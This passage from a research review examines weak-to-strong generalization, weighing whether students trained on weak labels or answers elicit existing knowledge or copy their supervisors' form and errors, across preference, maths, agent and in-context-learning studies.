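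House rules could lower the PGR even if the student uses everything it knew from pretraining. If a rule is simple enough for the weak supervisor to learn, the student can learn it from the weak labels, but this doesn't put the student ahead of the supervisor. If a rule is too subtle for the supervisor, the ceiling model may still learn it from correct labels, while the student has nothing to learn it from. Suppose the ceiling model is 10 points better than the supervisor and 8 of those points come from subtle house rules. A student that used everything it knew from pretraining would then recover only the other 2 points, a PGR of 20%.

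### Preferences that models already have

If people's preferences were largely missing from pretraining, a model shouldn't be able to label them by itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this on pairs of responses from the Alpaca dataset, where the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless one. They gave a base model no labels and instead searched for a set in which the model could predict each label from the others and no labels contradicted each other, such as A rated above B and B above A. They then finetuned the model on those labels.

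With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% after finetuning on human labels. Prompting the base model often did no better than guessing. So the model already contained usable information about what makes a response better, but prompting often failed to bring it out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for moral judgements. A reward model trained on self-generated labels reached 71.3–75.4% accuracy, close to that of one trained with human supervision.

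However, the Alpaca comparison favours widely shared preferences. Each human training label came from one person, but the test used the majority opinion of four, so a single annotator's unusual tastes would lower the score. In Burns and colleagues' test, the labels used to train the ceiling model came from the same sources as those used to score every model, so learning the annotators' habits would raise a model's score.

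Wen, Ankner and colleagues also made up a preference that no model could guess. They built pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned "sun", and asked the model only which poem was better. Their method did no better than chance. A weak supervisor that had learned the rule could pass it on through its labels, but that would teach the student a new rule rather than elicit something it already knew.

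The poems also show where Awano and Suzuki's argument for elicitation stops applying. Their proof covers reward models, but it assumes that pretraining has already narrowed the search, and they tested it only on synthetic data built to fit that assumption. Real preferences probably fall between general helpfulness, which a model can largely infer on its own, and the "sun" rule, which it can't.

### How much depends on the dataset?

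Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained weak-to-strong reward models on six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They tested each model on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category.

Even correct labels transferred poorly from one dataset to another. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on correct labels from HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3 but 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The same model scored 72.6% on Anthropic's data after training on Anthropic's labels. If labels only pointed to one shared concept of helpfulness, either set of labels should have worked about equally well.

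Averaged over all the transfers, models trained on correct labels from another dataset scored 5.22 points lower than models trained on correct labels from the test dataset. Naive training on weak labels lowered the score by a further 1.15 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of dataset rather than from weak supervision.

Annotation rules are only one possible reason. The preferred responses in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, compared with 56 in Anthropic's data, and the prompts are also much longer. HelpSteer3's labels come from several human annotators per pair, while those in UltraFeedback, the third helpfulness dataset, come from GPT-4's ratings. Le and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the prompts, the responses and the annotation rules.

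Their results on matching data are evidence that house rules don't fully explain the 10%. When Llama students were trained and tested on the same dataset, naive finetuning recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap. Each dataset presumably has its own rules, yet these students recovered far more of the gap than those of Burns and colleagues. The exact percentages aren't very reliable, because supervisor and ceiling were only about 2 to 5 points apart. For the Qwen models, the gap was sometimes less than 0.3 points, so their PGR, which ranged from about −89% to about 1,000%, means very little.

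The Llama students may have done better because they started as assistants that had already been through instruction tuning and preference training, while Burns and colleagues used base models. The qualities of a good response would be much more salient to such an assistant. But it would also have learned from other people's preference labels, so its success doesn't show that pretraining alone supplied the knowledge.

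Le and colleagues also added a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before weak-to-strong training. Although the penalty contains no information about preferences, it reduced the extra loss from weak labels on other datasets from 1.15 points to 0.23 on average. For the Llama student with weak HelpSteer3 labels, accuracy on Anthropic's data rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, about what correct HelpSteer3 labels had achieved. Naive finetuning had apparently disturbed representations that accuracy on other datasets depended on. This fits the theoretical analysis in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which finds that a scoring layer's performance on new responses depends largely on the structure of the representations beneath it.

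The penalty barely touches the larger loss of 5.22 points, which is where any house rules would show up.

### Public data and production data

Preferences are not always harder to recover than judgements with a definite right answer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong training, with a 4-billion-parameter base model as the student. Most of the earlier methods the researchers tuned by hand recovered only about 20% of the gap, both for chat preferences and for checking maths and code. The agents developed their best method on the preference data, where it recovered 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the same method recovered 94% in maths and 47% in coding.

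Another of the agents' methods reached 93% on preferences by relying heavily on what the strong model already represented. Without using any labels, it looked for a direction in the model's internal representations that consistently separated the two possible verdicts. It then used the weak labels to determine which end of the direction meant "better", and favoured training examples where the direction and the labels agreed. Even if the agents' repeated test scores inflated the 93% figure, it would be hard to get near it if the base model had no useful representation of these preferences.

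The label-correcting method gave no clear improvement on Anthropic's production preference data because the base model hardly favoured one response over the other. The researchers suspect that their question was too crude, since the model had to answer with a single token, "A" or "B". That would be an elicitation problem. The model could also show little preference if the labels followed Anthropic's house rules, or if the paired responses were nearly equal in quality.

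Burns and colleagues also used production data from the training of ChatGPT's reward models, where PGR was 10%. Low salience is a better-supported explanation for this result than house rules, because generative finetuning raised PGR without adding any preference labels, although leaked content may account for some of the rise. House rules could account for part of the gap that remained, but outside researchers can't measure how much because the data is proprietary.

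## What happens when the weak model writes whole answers?

A student that trains on written answers learns how to write them as well as what to put in them. Falcon's reply about *The Left Handed Gun* had a pirate's voice and the wrong actor, and finetuning treats both as the target. The training loss for a written answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_t* is the token at position *t*, and *y_{<t}* is the part of the answer before that token. Every token adds one term to the sum, whether it is part of "Arrr" or of the name "Wayne", and nothing marks which tokens belong to the voice and which to a claim.

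Written answers also change what a high PGR means. A student that learned only the format could outperform its supervisor on written answers, though not on yes-or-no questions. A large base model may be able to solve a maths problem but ramble, skip steps or never state a final answer. If a weak model's solutions teach it to write out the steps and finish with an answer, it can outperform the weak model using abilities it already had. Format learning alone can therefore produce a high PGR, and the question for each experiment is whether it explains the whole gain.

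### Taking the voice without the mistakes

Somerstep and colleagues treat weak-to-strong training as the transfer of a latent concept. The concept might be a persona such as the pirate. Nobody labels it, but the strong model can already express it. In their model, the strong base model's answers are a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, p(y \mid x, k)$$

Here *k* is a concept, *w_k* is the weight the model gives it, and *p(y | x, k)* describes how the model answers question *x* given that concept. Alignment changes only the weights *w_k*, so this is close to a formal version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The weak model has the right weights because it has learned to talk like a pirate, but its answers as a pirate are less accurate than the strong model's.

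A made-up example shows why plain finetuning falls short. Suppose the correct answer is 10. The strong model answers 10 when it uses the right concept and 1 when it uses the wrong one. It uses the right one a third of the time, so its average answer is 4. The weak model always uses the right concept but answers 8. Plain finetuning pulls the strong model towards the weak answers, so its average ends up between 4 and 8. Training on more weak answers only brings that average closer to 8. The strong model could already answer 10 before finetuning, but nothing in the training rewards that answer.

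Somerstep and colleagues prove that plain finetuning has a limit of this kind. They propose refinement instead, in which the strong model reads weak answers in its prompt and writes new ones. In one version, the prompt contains several of the weak model's question-and-answer pairs as examples, and the strong model answers a new question. In another, the strong model gets the weak answer to a question and improves it. The researchers then finetune the strong model on the new answers. The weak model's mistakes can reach the finetuned model only if the strong model copies them from the prompt.

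In the example, suppose that reading the weak answers raises the weight on the right concept from a third to 90%. The new answers would then average 9.1, which is better than plain finetuning can do. Somerstep and colleagues report that refinement worked in several alignment tasks, including learning a persona.

### What refinement leaves behind

The missing 0.9 is the subject of a later paper, mostly by the same researchers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that refined answers generally don't match the target either, however much data there is. The strong model has to infer the concept from the weak answers, and it keeps giving some weight to the wrong ones. When it corrects a single numerical answer, the weight left on a wrong concept *k* is at most about

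$$p(k \mid x)\, e^{-c\,\Delta_k^2(x)}$$

Here, *p(k | x)* is the weight before the strong model reads the weak answer, *c* is a constant, and *Δ_k(x)* is the distance between the answers the strong model would expect under the wrong concept and those the weak model gives under the right one. A single weak answer reveals the concept if a pirate and a plain speaker would answer the question very differently, but it hardly helps if they would answer almost alike. Refinement can also fail if the weak model's pirate answers are unlike any the strong model expects from a pirate.

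The later paper also describes an idealised procedure that avoids both problems. It separates the concepts in the strong model's own answers, uses the weak answers only to choose the concept that matches them best, and then trains the strong model on its own answers for that concept.

Somerstep and colleagues compared how well the three methods taught a persona. Falcon 7B, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and a Mistral model wrote the weak answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the strong student. For the idealised procedure, they sorted the student's own answers into clusters and finetuned it on the cluster closest to the weak answers. They scored accuracy and use of the persona separately, on shortened versions of two standard tests. Plain finetuning made the student less accurate. Refinement kept its accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona, while the idealised procedure preserved accuracy and transferred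 the persona fully.

This is good evidence that finetuning on written answers copies content along with form. GPT-4o-mini was already an assistant, so a failure to write proper answers can't explain its loss of accuracy. The persona can't explain it either, because the idealised procedure taught the persona without reducing accuracy. But the experiment doesn't show that the weak answers were needed to produce the persona. GPT-4o-mini can probably talk like a pirate when asked, and the experiment didn't test a prompt that asks it to.

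Separating concepts is also much easier for personas than for mathematical ability, and the researchers warn that their procedure may not be practical for mathematics. On GSM8K they tested only the other two methods, plain finetuning and refinement, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the student. Plain finetuning on solutions by three small models didn't improve the student's mathematical ability, even though those models had first trained on good solutions. Refinement did better, but not as well as training on solutions by GPT-4o. That gap may be partly due to new mathematics the student learned from GPT-4o's solutions, rather than knowledge that refinement failed to bring out.

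### Small reasoners as teachers

Most experiments with written answers give each answer a single score, so they can't separate form from content as directly. Two use maths. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained large base models on solutions by much smaller reasoning models. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used small chat models as teachers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the weak model's output is a trajectory, a record of an agent's actions and their results. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) covers general chat.

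| Experiment | Weak model | Student | Student before training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 reasoners, 0.5–14 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7–32 billion | Base model | Correct answers |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, DeepSeek 7B Chat | Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek 67B | Base model | Correct answers |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama-2-7B and others, trained on expert demonstrations | Llama-2-13B and others | Unclear | Reward from a simulated environment |
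| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct | Assistant | Preference of a GPT-4 judge |

Yuan and colleagues' teachers were small models that reinforcement learning had taught to work through a problem at length. The students were base models that lacked this style of reasoning. In the main example, the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and solved 59.0% of a 500-problem test from the MATH dataset. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 60.2% before finetuning and 71.2% after finetuning on the teacher's solutions to other MATH problems. When the researchers finetuned it only on solutions with the right final answer, it solved 79.0%, close to the 80.2% that the same student reached through reinforcement learning.

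The researchers summarise these results with a version of PGR that uses the student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling. This PGR is 94% when the student trains on the filtered solutions and 58% when it trains on all of them. Filtering requires an answer key, so only the 58% was achieved without one. With correct answers as rewards, reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts did slightly better than training on the filtered solutions and needed no weak teacher, but it took about 25 times as much training time.

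Much of the gain probably came from learning to give answers in a usable form. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the untrained student scored 14.1%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the student apparently often failed to give a usable answer. After training on the weak solutions, it scored 31.8%, and correcting that failure could account for most of the rise.

A comparison of two teachers provides further evidence. A student taught by the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner scored 71.2% on MATH, while one taught by a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 67.2%. The larger teacher was about as accurate on MATH and much more accurate on a set of competition problems (42.5% against 27.5%), but it didn't reason at length. In one case, the small teacher wrote a well-organised solution with wrong arithmetic, and the student kept the organisation and got the arithmetic right.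 The student's solution was 984 tokens long, compared with 307 before training.

Training on solutions with wrong final answers also improved the student. Averaged over five tests, the student scored 30.7% before training, 43.8% after training on only wrong solutions and 50.8% after training on only right ones. The wrong solutions produced about two thirds of the gain that the right ones did, much like wrong traces from capable models.

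Form can't be the whole explanation, however, because the solutions of a half-billion-parameter reasoner made the same student worse. This teacher had also learned to reason step by step, but it solved only 32.2% of the MATH test. Training on all its solutions lowered the student from 60.2% to 52.0%, while training on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2%. Wrong solutions from so small a model may be badly organised as well as wrong, so the 17-point difference isn't purely an effect of content. But the student must have learned something harmful besides how to lay out an answer. (The researchers' version of PGR is still 41% for the student that got worse, because its teacher was so weak.)

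The main comparisons don't include the untrained student with a few of the teacher's solutions in its prompt. If that student also reached about 71%, the weak solutions would mostly have shown it how to answer. Another useful comparison would be the student finetuned on its own correct solutions, since those would contain no content from the weak teacher.

### Worked solutions and bare answers

Shi and colleagues trained base models on step-by-step solutions written by chat models. The base models did better than the chat models that taught them in all four comparisons, though only barely in one. They improved further when the researchers filtered the solutions.

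| Student and test | Weak model | All weak solutions | Best filtered set | Best after relabelling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

The untrained students' scores are missing, so we can't tell whether training on all the weak solutions made Llama 3 70B better or worse at GSM8K than it would have been with a good prompt. Reporting the base model's score with a few worked examples in the prompt would settle this.

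Shi and colleagues compared worked solutions with bare final answers on GSM8K. With worked solutions, the weak model scored 74.8% and the student 75.2%. With bare answers, they scored 14.6% and 13.6%. The researchers conclude that weak-to-strong training fails on reasoning tasks without written steps, but the student is within about a point of its supervisor in both cases. Writing out the steps has a far bigger effect, raising both models' scores by about 60 points. PGR doesn't measure this gain because it only compares the student with a supervisor that writes in the same way.

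The filter's effect looks more like one of content. The weak model answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept its most common answer only if it came up often enough. Filtering raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.2% to 80.3%, although the same weak model wrote the solutions in both cases. But the researchers also removed responses with no valid answer or without step-by-step reasoning, so the filter improved the form of the training set too. Applying only the format check to the full set of solutions would show how much of the five-point gain came from better form.

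Filtering too strictly lowered accuracy. When the researchers kept only questions on which all ten answers agreed, Llama 3 70B scored 22.6% on MATH, slightly below the weak model. Stricter filters left easier problems, lowering the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and cut the share of counting and probability problems from 10.8% to 4.3%. If the student needed to learn only a layout, easy problems should have worked about as well as hard ones. However, easy problems might have taught it to write solutions too short for hard problems, in which case the harm would still come from the form of the solutions.

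To get the dropped hard problems back, the researchers had the finetuned student answer them and filtered its answers in the same way. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on both sets of answers. The relabelling column in the table shows the results. Some of the training answers come from the stronger model, so the gains aren't all due to the weak one.

The best scores are also somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever of many filter settings scored highest on the test itself. For DeepSeek on MATH, the best setting had a PGR of 127% on the 500-problem test but 107% on the full 5,000-problem test.

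### Learning from an agent's attempts

Ye and colleagues had language models act as agents in three simulated environments: an online shop, a set of simple science experiments and a household. At each step, the agent writes a thought and a command, such as a search or a click. In the shop, an invalid command does nothing, so an agent has to learn the command format before it can score.

The researchers first trained the weak agent, Llama-2-7B, on expert demonstrations. The agent then attempted each task several times, and the environment scored every attempt. The researchers merged the attempts into a tree, in which attempts shared a branch until their actions differed. They used this tree to train the student, Llama-2-13B, in two ways. The first used pairs of attempts to train the student to prefer whichever continuation scored higher after they split. The second used Monte Carlo tree search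 to assemble one good sequence of actions for the student to imitate. This search repeatedly explores the branches and favours those with high rewards.

| Model | Shop | Science | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, expert demonstrations (weak agent) | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| 13B, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| 13B, expert demonstrations and its own scored attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
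| 13B, preferences from the weak agent's tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| 13B, tree search on the weak agent's attempts | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

Ye and colleagues state that the weak agent's attempts recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of the ceiling model, which had trained on expert demonstrations and then learned to prefer them to its own attempts. The 39.4% figure doesn't follow from the average rewards in the table. With those rewards, the usual formula for performance gap recovered (PGR) gives 54% to 90% for the preference method and 88% to 108% for tree search.

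The command format alone can't explain these results. The 13-billion-parameter model in the second row learned the same format from expert demonstrations, but it scored lower in all three environments than the students trained on the weak agent's tree. It is unclear whether the students were also trained on those demonstrations before the tree. If they were, they would already have learned the format.

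The gain more likely came from the reward. The environment scored each of the weak agent's attempts, and the researchers used those scores to choose what the student should imitate. The weak agent therefore mainly supplied the attempts, and the student received correct information about which actions worked, which it does not get in naive finetuning.

The third row of the table comes closest to testing this, because the strong model learned from its own attempts, scored by the same environment. It did slightly worse than the model trained on preferences from the weak agent's tree. But the researchers paired its attempts without a tree, and the tree seems to matter. In a household test with Llama3-8B, randomly paired weak attempts raised the score from 59.7 to 60.4, preferences from the tree raised it to 61.9, and tree search to 65.7. The researchers didn't test tree search on the strong model's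 own attempts. If that did equally well, nothing in the weak agent's behaviour would have been essential.

### When a judge prefers the answer

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* tests students that were already assistants, so they had no basic format left to learn. Plain finetuning on answers by the 3-billion-parameter model lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 35.2 to 23.4 on two chat benchmarks, where GPT-4 compares each response with one from a reference model. In separate tests scored by correctness, plain finetuning lowered Qwen's accuracy from 80.4% to 75.3% on GSM8K and from 71.8% to 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

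GPT-3.5-Turbo was also already an assistant, and it gained no mathematical ability from plain training on weak solutions. The base models in the studies by Yuan and colleagues and Shi and colleagues usually outperformed their teachers. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if a student mainly learns a way of answering from weak answers.

The contrastive method gets much better results. The researchers first gave the weak model preference training, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model to rank its responses. They then generated new answers by comparing the weak model before and after this training. Each possible next token gets a score:

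$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{after}}$$

*p_before* and *p_after* are the token's probabilities before and after preference training, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. With *α* at 0.5, a token that rose from 5% to 20% scores about −0.11, while one that stayed at 40% scores about −0.46. The method picks the first token, even though it is less likely, because preference training raised its probability. A separate rule excludes very improbable tokens.

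The student trains on these answers and is then trained to prefer them to its own. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average rose from 35.2 to 52.7, and Llama3-8B-Instruct's from 26.5 to 41.6. Their MMLU and GSM8K scores moved by less than half a point, so the students did much better with the judge but not noticeably better on these exams.

Style is an obvious explanation. The method exaggerates whatever preference training changed, and Lin and colleagues found that the tokens that differ between base and finetuned models are mostly stylistic. The student also had room to learn style from the weak model. After preference training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 37.8 on the chat benchmarks, while its supposedly stronger student averaged 35.2.

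Length and formatting explain part of Qwen's gain and rather little of Llama's, based on versions of the benchmarks that correct for style. On AlpacaEval 2, correcting for response length reduced Qwen's gain in win rate from 21.7 points to 10.7 and Llama's from 13.1 to 10.2. On Arena-Hard, correcting for style reduced Qwen's gain from 21.1 points to 16.2 and slightly increased Llama's. GPT-5 and a small sample of human raters ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-4 did, but they may favor the same style.

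The gain that remains after these corrections could come from better content, such as more relevant or complete advice, which MMLU and GSM8K wouldn't measure, or from tone or organisation that the corrections miss. To find out, the researchers could check the claims in the judged responses for accuracy. They could also train another student on the contrastive answers with factual errors added and the wording otherwise unchanged. If the judge rated that student just as highly, the gain would have come from the form of the answers.

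## How does the size of the student change the answer?

A larger student has more knowledge for weak labels to bring out, but it also has more capacity to learn its supervisor's mistakes, so in principle increasing its size could favour either reading. The results depend on the task, and they are easy to misread because "a stronger student" can mean several things.

### Size, distance and existing skill

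A student's size is its number of parameters or the amount of compute used to pretrain it. Its distance from the supervisor is the gap between the two models in size or ability. Its existing skill is how well it does the task before it trains on weak labels. All three usually rise together. If researchers keep the same supervisor and use a larger student, the distance grows, and the student probably knows more about the task too. But a very large model can still be bad at a task that its pretraining text hardly covered.

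Burns and colleagues paired students of many sizes with supervisors of many sizes, which partly separates the effect of the student's size from the effect of its distance from the supervisor. The table shows the results of naive finetuning when the student grew and the supervisor stayed the same.

| Task | PGR as the student grows | Student-supervisor agreement as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
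| Language datasets | Rises | Falls |
| Chess puzzles | Falls | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Stays low, with little trend | Falls |

The distance between supervisor and student also grows if the supervisor shrinks. On the language datasets, a smaller supervisor lowered PGR while a larger student raised it, so distance alone can't explain those results. On chess, PGR fell in both cases, as we would expect if distance were the main problem.

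Results from bootstrapping support that explanation for chess. In bootstrapping, the final student learns from a model only somewhat smaller than itself. Accuracy kept rising with the student's size under bootstrapping, whereas it levelled off under naive finetuning. But each bootstrapping step used 50,000 new puzzles, so the bootstrapped students also benefited from more data.

PGR can fall even when the score doesn't, because the strong ceiling is usually higher for a stronger student. Burns and colleagues also tested image classification, with AlexNet as the supervisor. The students were simple classifiers built on two DINO models, one stronger than the other, which had learned from images without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The weaker student scored 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%, and the stronger student scored 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%. The stronger student improved on AlexNet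 by 7.6 points and the weaker one by only 4.1, but the stronger student's PGR was lower, at 42% compared with 58%.

Similarly, in chess, students of all sizes scored about the same when trained by the smallest supervisors, even though larger students had higher ceilings. Burns and colleagues thought some of the accuracy curves might even slope downward for the largest students.

### Copying less and recovering less

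Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor on the language datasets and reward modelling, separating questions the supervisor got right from those it got wrong. As students got larger, agreement fell most clearly on the questions the supervisor got wrong. This surprised them, since a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels, including the mistakes. The result fits the elicitation reading well, because a student that relies on its own knowledge should reject more wrong labels as that knowledge improves.

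But some of the decline would happen even if imitation didn't change. When the supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, a student that agrees with it is also wrong, and larger models are wrong less often. Suppose small models trained on correct labels get 30% of questions wrong and large ones 10%, and their errors are independent of the supervisor's. Agreement with the supervisor's mistakes would then drop from 30% to 10%, even though none of these models had seen a weak label. The decline therefore shows that large students don't absorb all of their supervisor's errors, but it is weaker evidence that they imitate less than small students do.

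Disagreement with the supervisor is also a less reliable sign of elicitation in chess than on yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. A chess student can reject a bad move and play a different bad move. Suppose a supervisor solves 200 of 1,000 puzzles. A small student copies 300 of the 800 wrong moves and solves 250 puzzles. A larger student copies only 200 wrong moves and solves 280 puzzles. If their ceilings are 350 and 600 puzzles, PGR falls from 33% to 20%. The larger student copies less, but it plays wrong moves of its own on at least 320 puzzles, many of which it could have solved with better training.

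Larger models solved more chess puzzles before finetuning, so the real students had plenty of skill to bring out. Yet some students with much weaker supervisors lost part of that skill. They were not just copying, since larger students agreed less with their supervisors, but they were not making full use of what they knew either. Finetuning on bad moves may have disrupted the students' own ability without replacing it with the supervisor's.

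The training schedule may partly explain the contrast between the two tasks. The chess students made five passes through 50,000 weakly labelled puzzles without early stopping, while the language students made two passes through their data with early stopping. The chess students therefore had more opportunity to overfit, and a shorter run might have reduced the contrast.

A student model's existing skill affects what it learns, even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues rated the difficulty of language questions by the smallest model that consistently answered them correctly. They then trained models on correct labels, using the same number of examples each time but raising the maximum difficulty. As the training set included harder questions, small models became more accurate at first, then less accurate, generally once some questions were too hard for them. Large models often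 did well after training only on easy questions. Even a correct label can evidently mislead a model that doesn't understand the question, though it can help one that does.

### When five examples are enough

If weak labels only identify a task, a few of them in a prompt should work nearly as well as thousands in finetuning. Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven of the language datasets, with five labelled examples in each prompt. With correct labels, prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but improved sharply for the larger ones, and on many tasks the largest models did about as well with prompting as with finetuning. With weak labels, prompting again worked poorly for the smaller students, but for the largest it matched or beat naive finetuning.

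Five yes-or-no labels hold at most five bits, far too little to convey a supervisor's habits or much knowledge, so the largest students must have relied almost entirely on what they already knew. This is some of the best evidence for elicitation in very large students, because it suggests that the thousands of extra labels in naive finetuning added little of value.

But equal scores don't prove that the two methods taught the same things. Thousands of labels might define the task more precisely and also teach more of the supervisor's errors, and the two effects could cancel out. Finetuning with the confidence loss, which helps large students and slightly harms small ones, generally did better than prompting, so the five examples had not brought out everything the student could do. Burns and colleagues also suspect that pretraining had included similar questions, which would especially help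 prompting. Five examples might not be enough, even for a very large model, on a task with no close match in the pretraining text.

Poor results from prompting are harder to interpret. A small model may lack the knowledge needed to answer, or it may have that knowledge but make poor use of examples in a prompt. Finetuning could then improve its accuracy by adding new knowledge or by bringing out knowledge that the prompt did not.

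Instruction tuning depends on size too, though apparently less. Besides the 65-billion-parameter LIMA, Zhou and colleagues finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. They could do this with 1,000 examples, but training was more stable with at least 2,000. Using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source didn't improve ChatGPT's ratings of the responses. So the smaller model may have needed about twice as many demonstrations, but it still quickly learned what it could from them. This is only weak evidence that size matters, because the stability finding comes from preliminary experiments and doesn't measure the quality of the responses.

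### Random, meaningless and flipped labels

Experiments with prompts can also separate recognising a task from learning how inputs and labels go together. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. In one version of the prompts, the usual label words were assigned at random, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". A model could still tell from such a prompt that the task was to judge sentiment, and which words to answer with. In another version, the labels were correct, but numbers replaced the words and the prompt didn't describe the task, so the model had to work out from the examples what "0" and "1" meant.

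When labels were random, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about ten points above chance with eight examples. When labels were numbers, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, but accuracy rose steeply with size. The largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with numbers as with ordinary labels when given 16 examples. The improvement was greater for sentiment than for the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

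Pan and colleagues call the first ability task recognition and the second task learning. Even if only task learning improves with size, much of the improvement in these experiments is compatible with elicitation, because a model that discovers that "0" means "negative" has learned a new name for a concept it already had. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such learning could be an advanced form of task recognition. A student in a weak-to-strong experiment also has to work out what "yes" refers to from the pairs of questions and labels, even if it already knows every answer.

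Labels that contradict what a model knows are a stricter test. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer. Small models' scores changed little and often stayed above chance.

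Factors other than size also affected the results. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. The researchers counted it as "small" because it behaved like the smaller GPT-3 models, so their conclusion about large models is partly a matter of definition. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% with flipped labels, but the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

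Newer small models respond more to flipped labels than the small models of 2023 did. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 assistant correctly classified 90.4% of film reviews in one dataset with no examples, and 47.4% with eight examples whose labels were flipped. On a second set of reviews, its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 48.4%. The model stopped using the labels in their usual sense but didn't consistently reverse them.

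Krishna Kumar's "override rate" of exactly zero doesn't support the paper's conclusion that prompts can't reverse the meaning of labels in models of this size. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model. Accuracy on sentiment did fall, by 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and by over 40 with eight, so more examples might have pushed it below chance. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but an 8-billion-parameter model now seems to behave roughly as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did, so parameter count is a poor measure of this ability.

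### Separate parts of the same model

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the two abilities in six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They classed a head as a recognition head if its output strongly favoured the possible labels over other words, and as a learning head if its output favoured the correct label over the other labels.

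They then disabled the top 3% of each type of head. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still permitted labels. The difference between giving a permitted label and choosing the right one is close to the distinction between format and content.

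The "learning" heads may partly apply old knowledge. They attended mostly to the new question rather than to the labels in the examples, as we would expect if the model could already judge the question. But when Yang and colleagues replaced the label words with arbitrary ones like "0" and "1", disabling these heads still hurt performance a lot. The heads therefore also seem to help when the model has to get the meaning of the labels from the examples.

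When the model was tested on writing film reviews, adding the output of the learning heads improved its responses more than adding the output of the recognition heads. This task has no fixed list of answers, so recognising the permitted ones is less useful. Yang and colleagues don't report how the balance between the two types of head changes with model size. Their results show that the two abilities are partly independent, so a larger model could be better at both.

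### Why follow flipped labels but not a supervisor's mistakes?

Larger models are more likely to follow wrong labels in a prompt, yet larger students copy fewer of a weak supervisor's errors. The most likely reason is that the labels are wrong in different ways. The wrong labels in the prompt are flipped, so the rule "give the opposite answer" explains all of them. A weak supervisor usually gets most labels right, and its mistakes rarely follow such a simple rule. A model good at finding a simple rule that fits its labels would follow the flipped labels but ignore many of the supervisor's mistakes.

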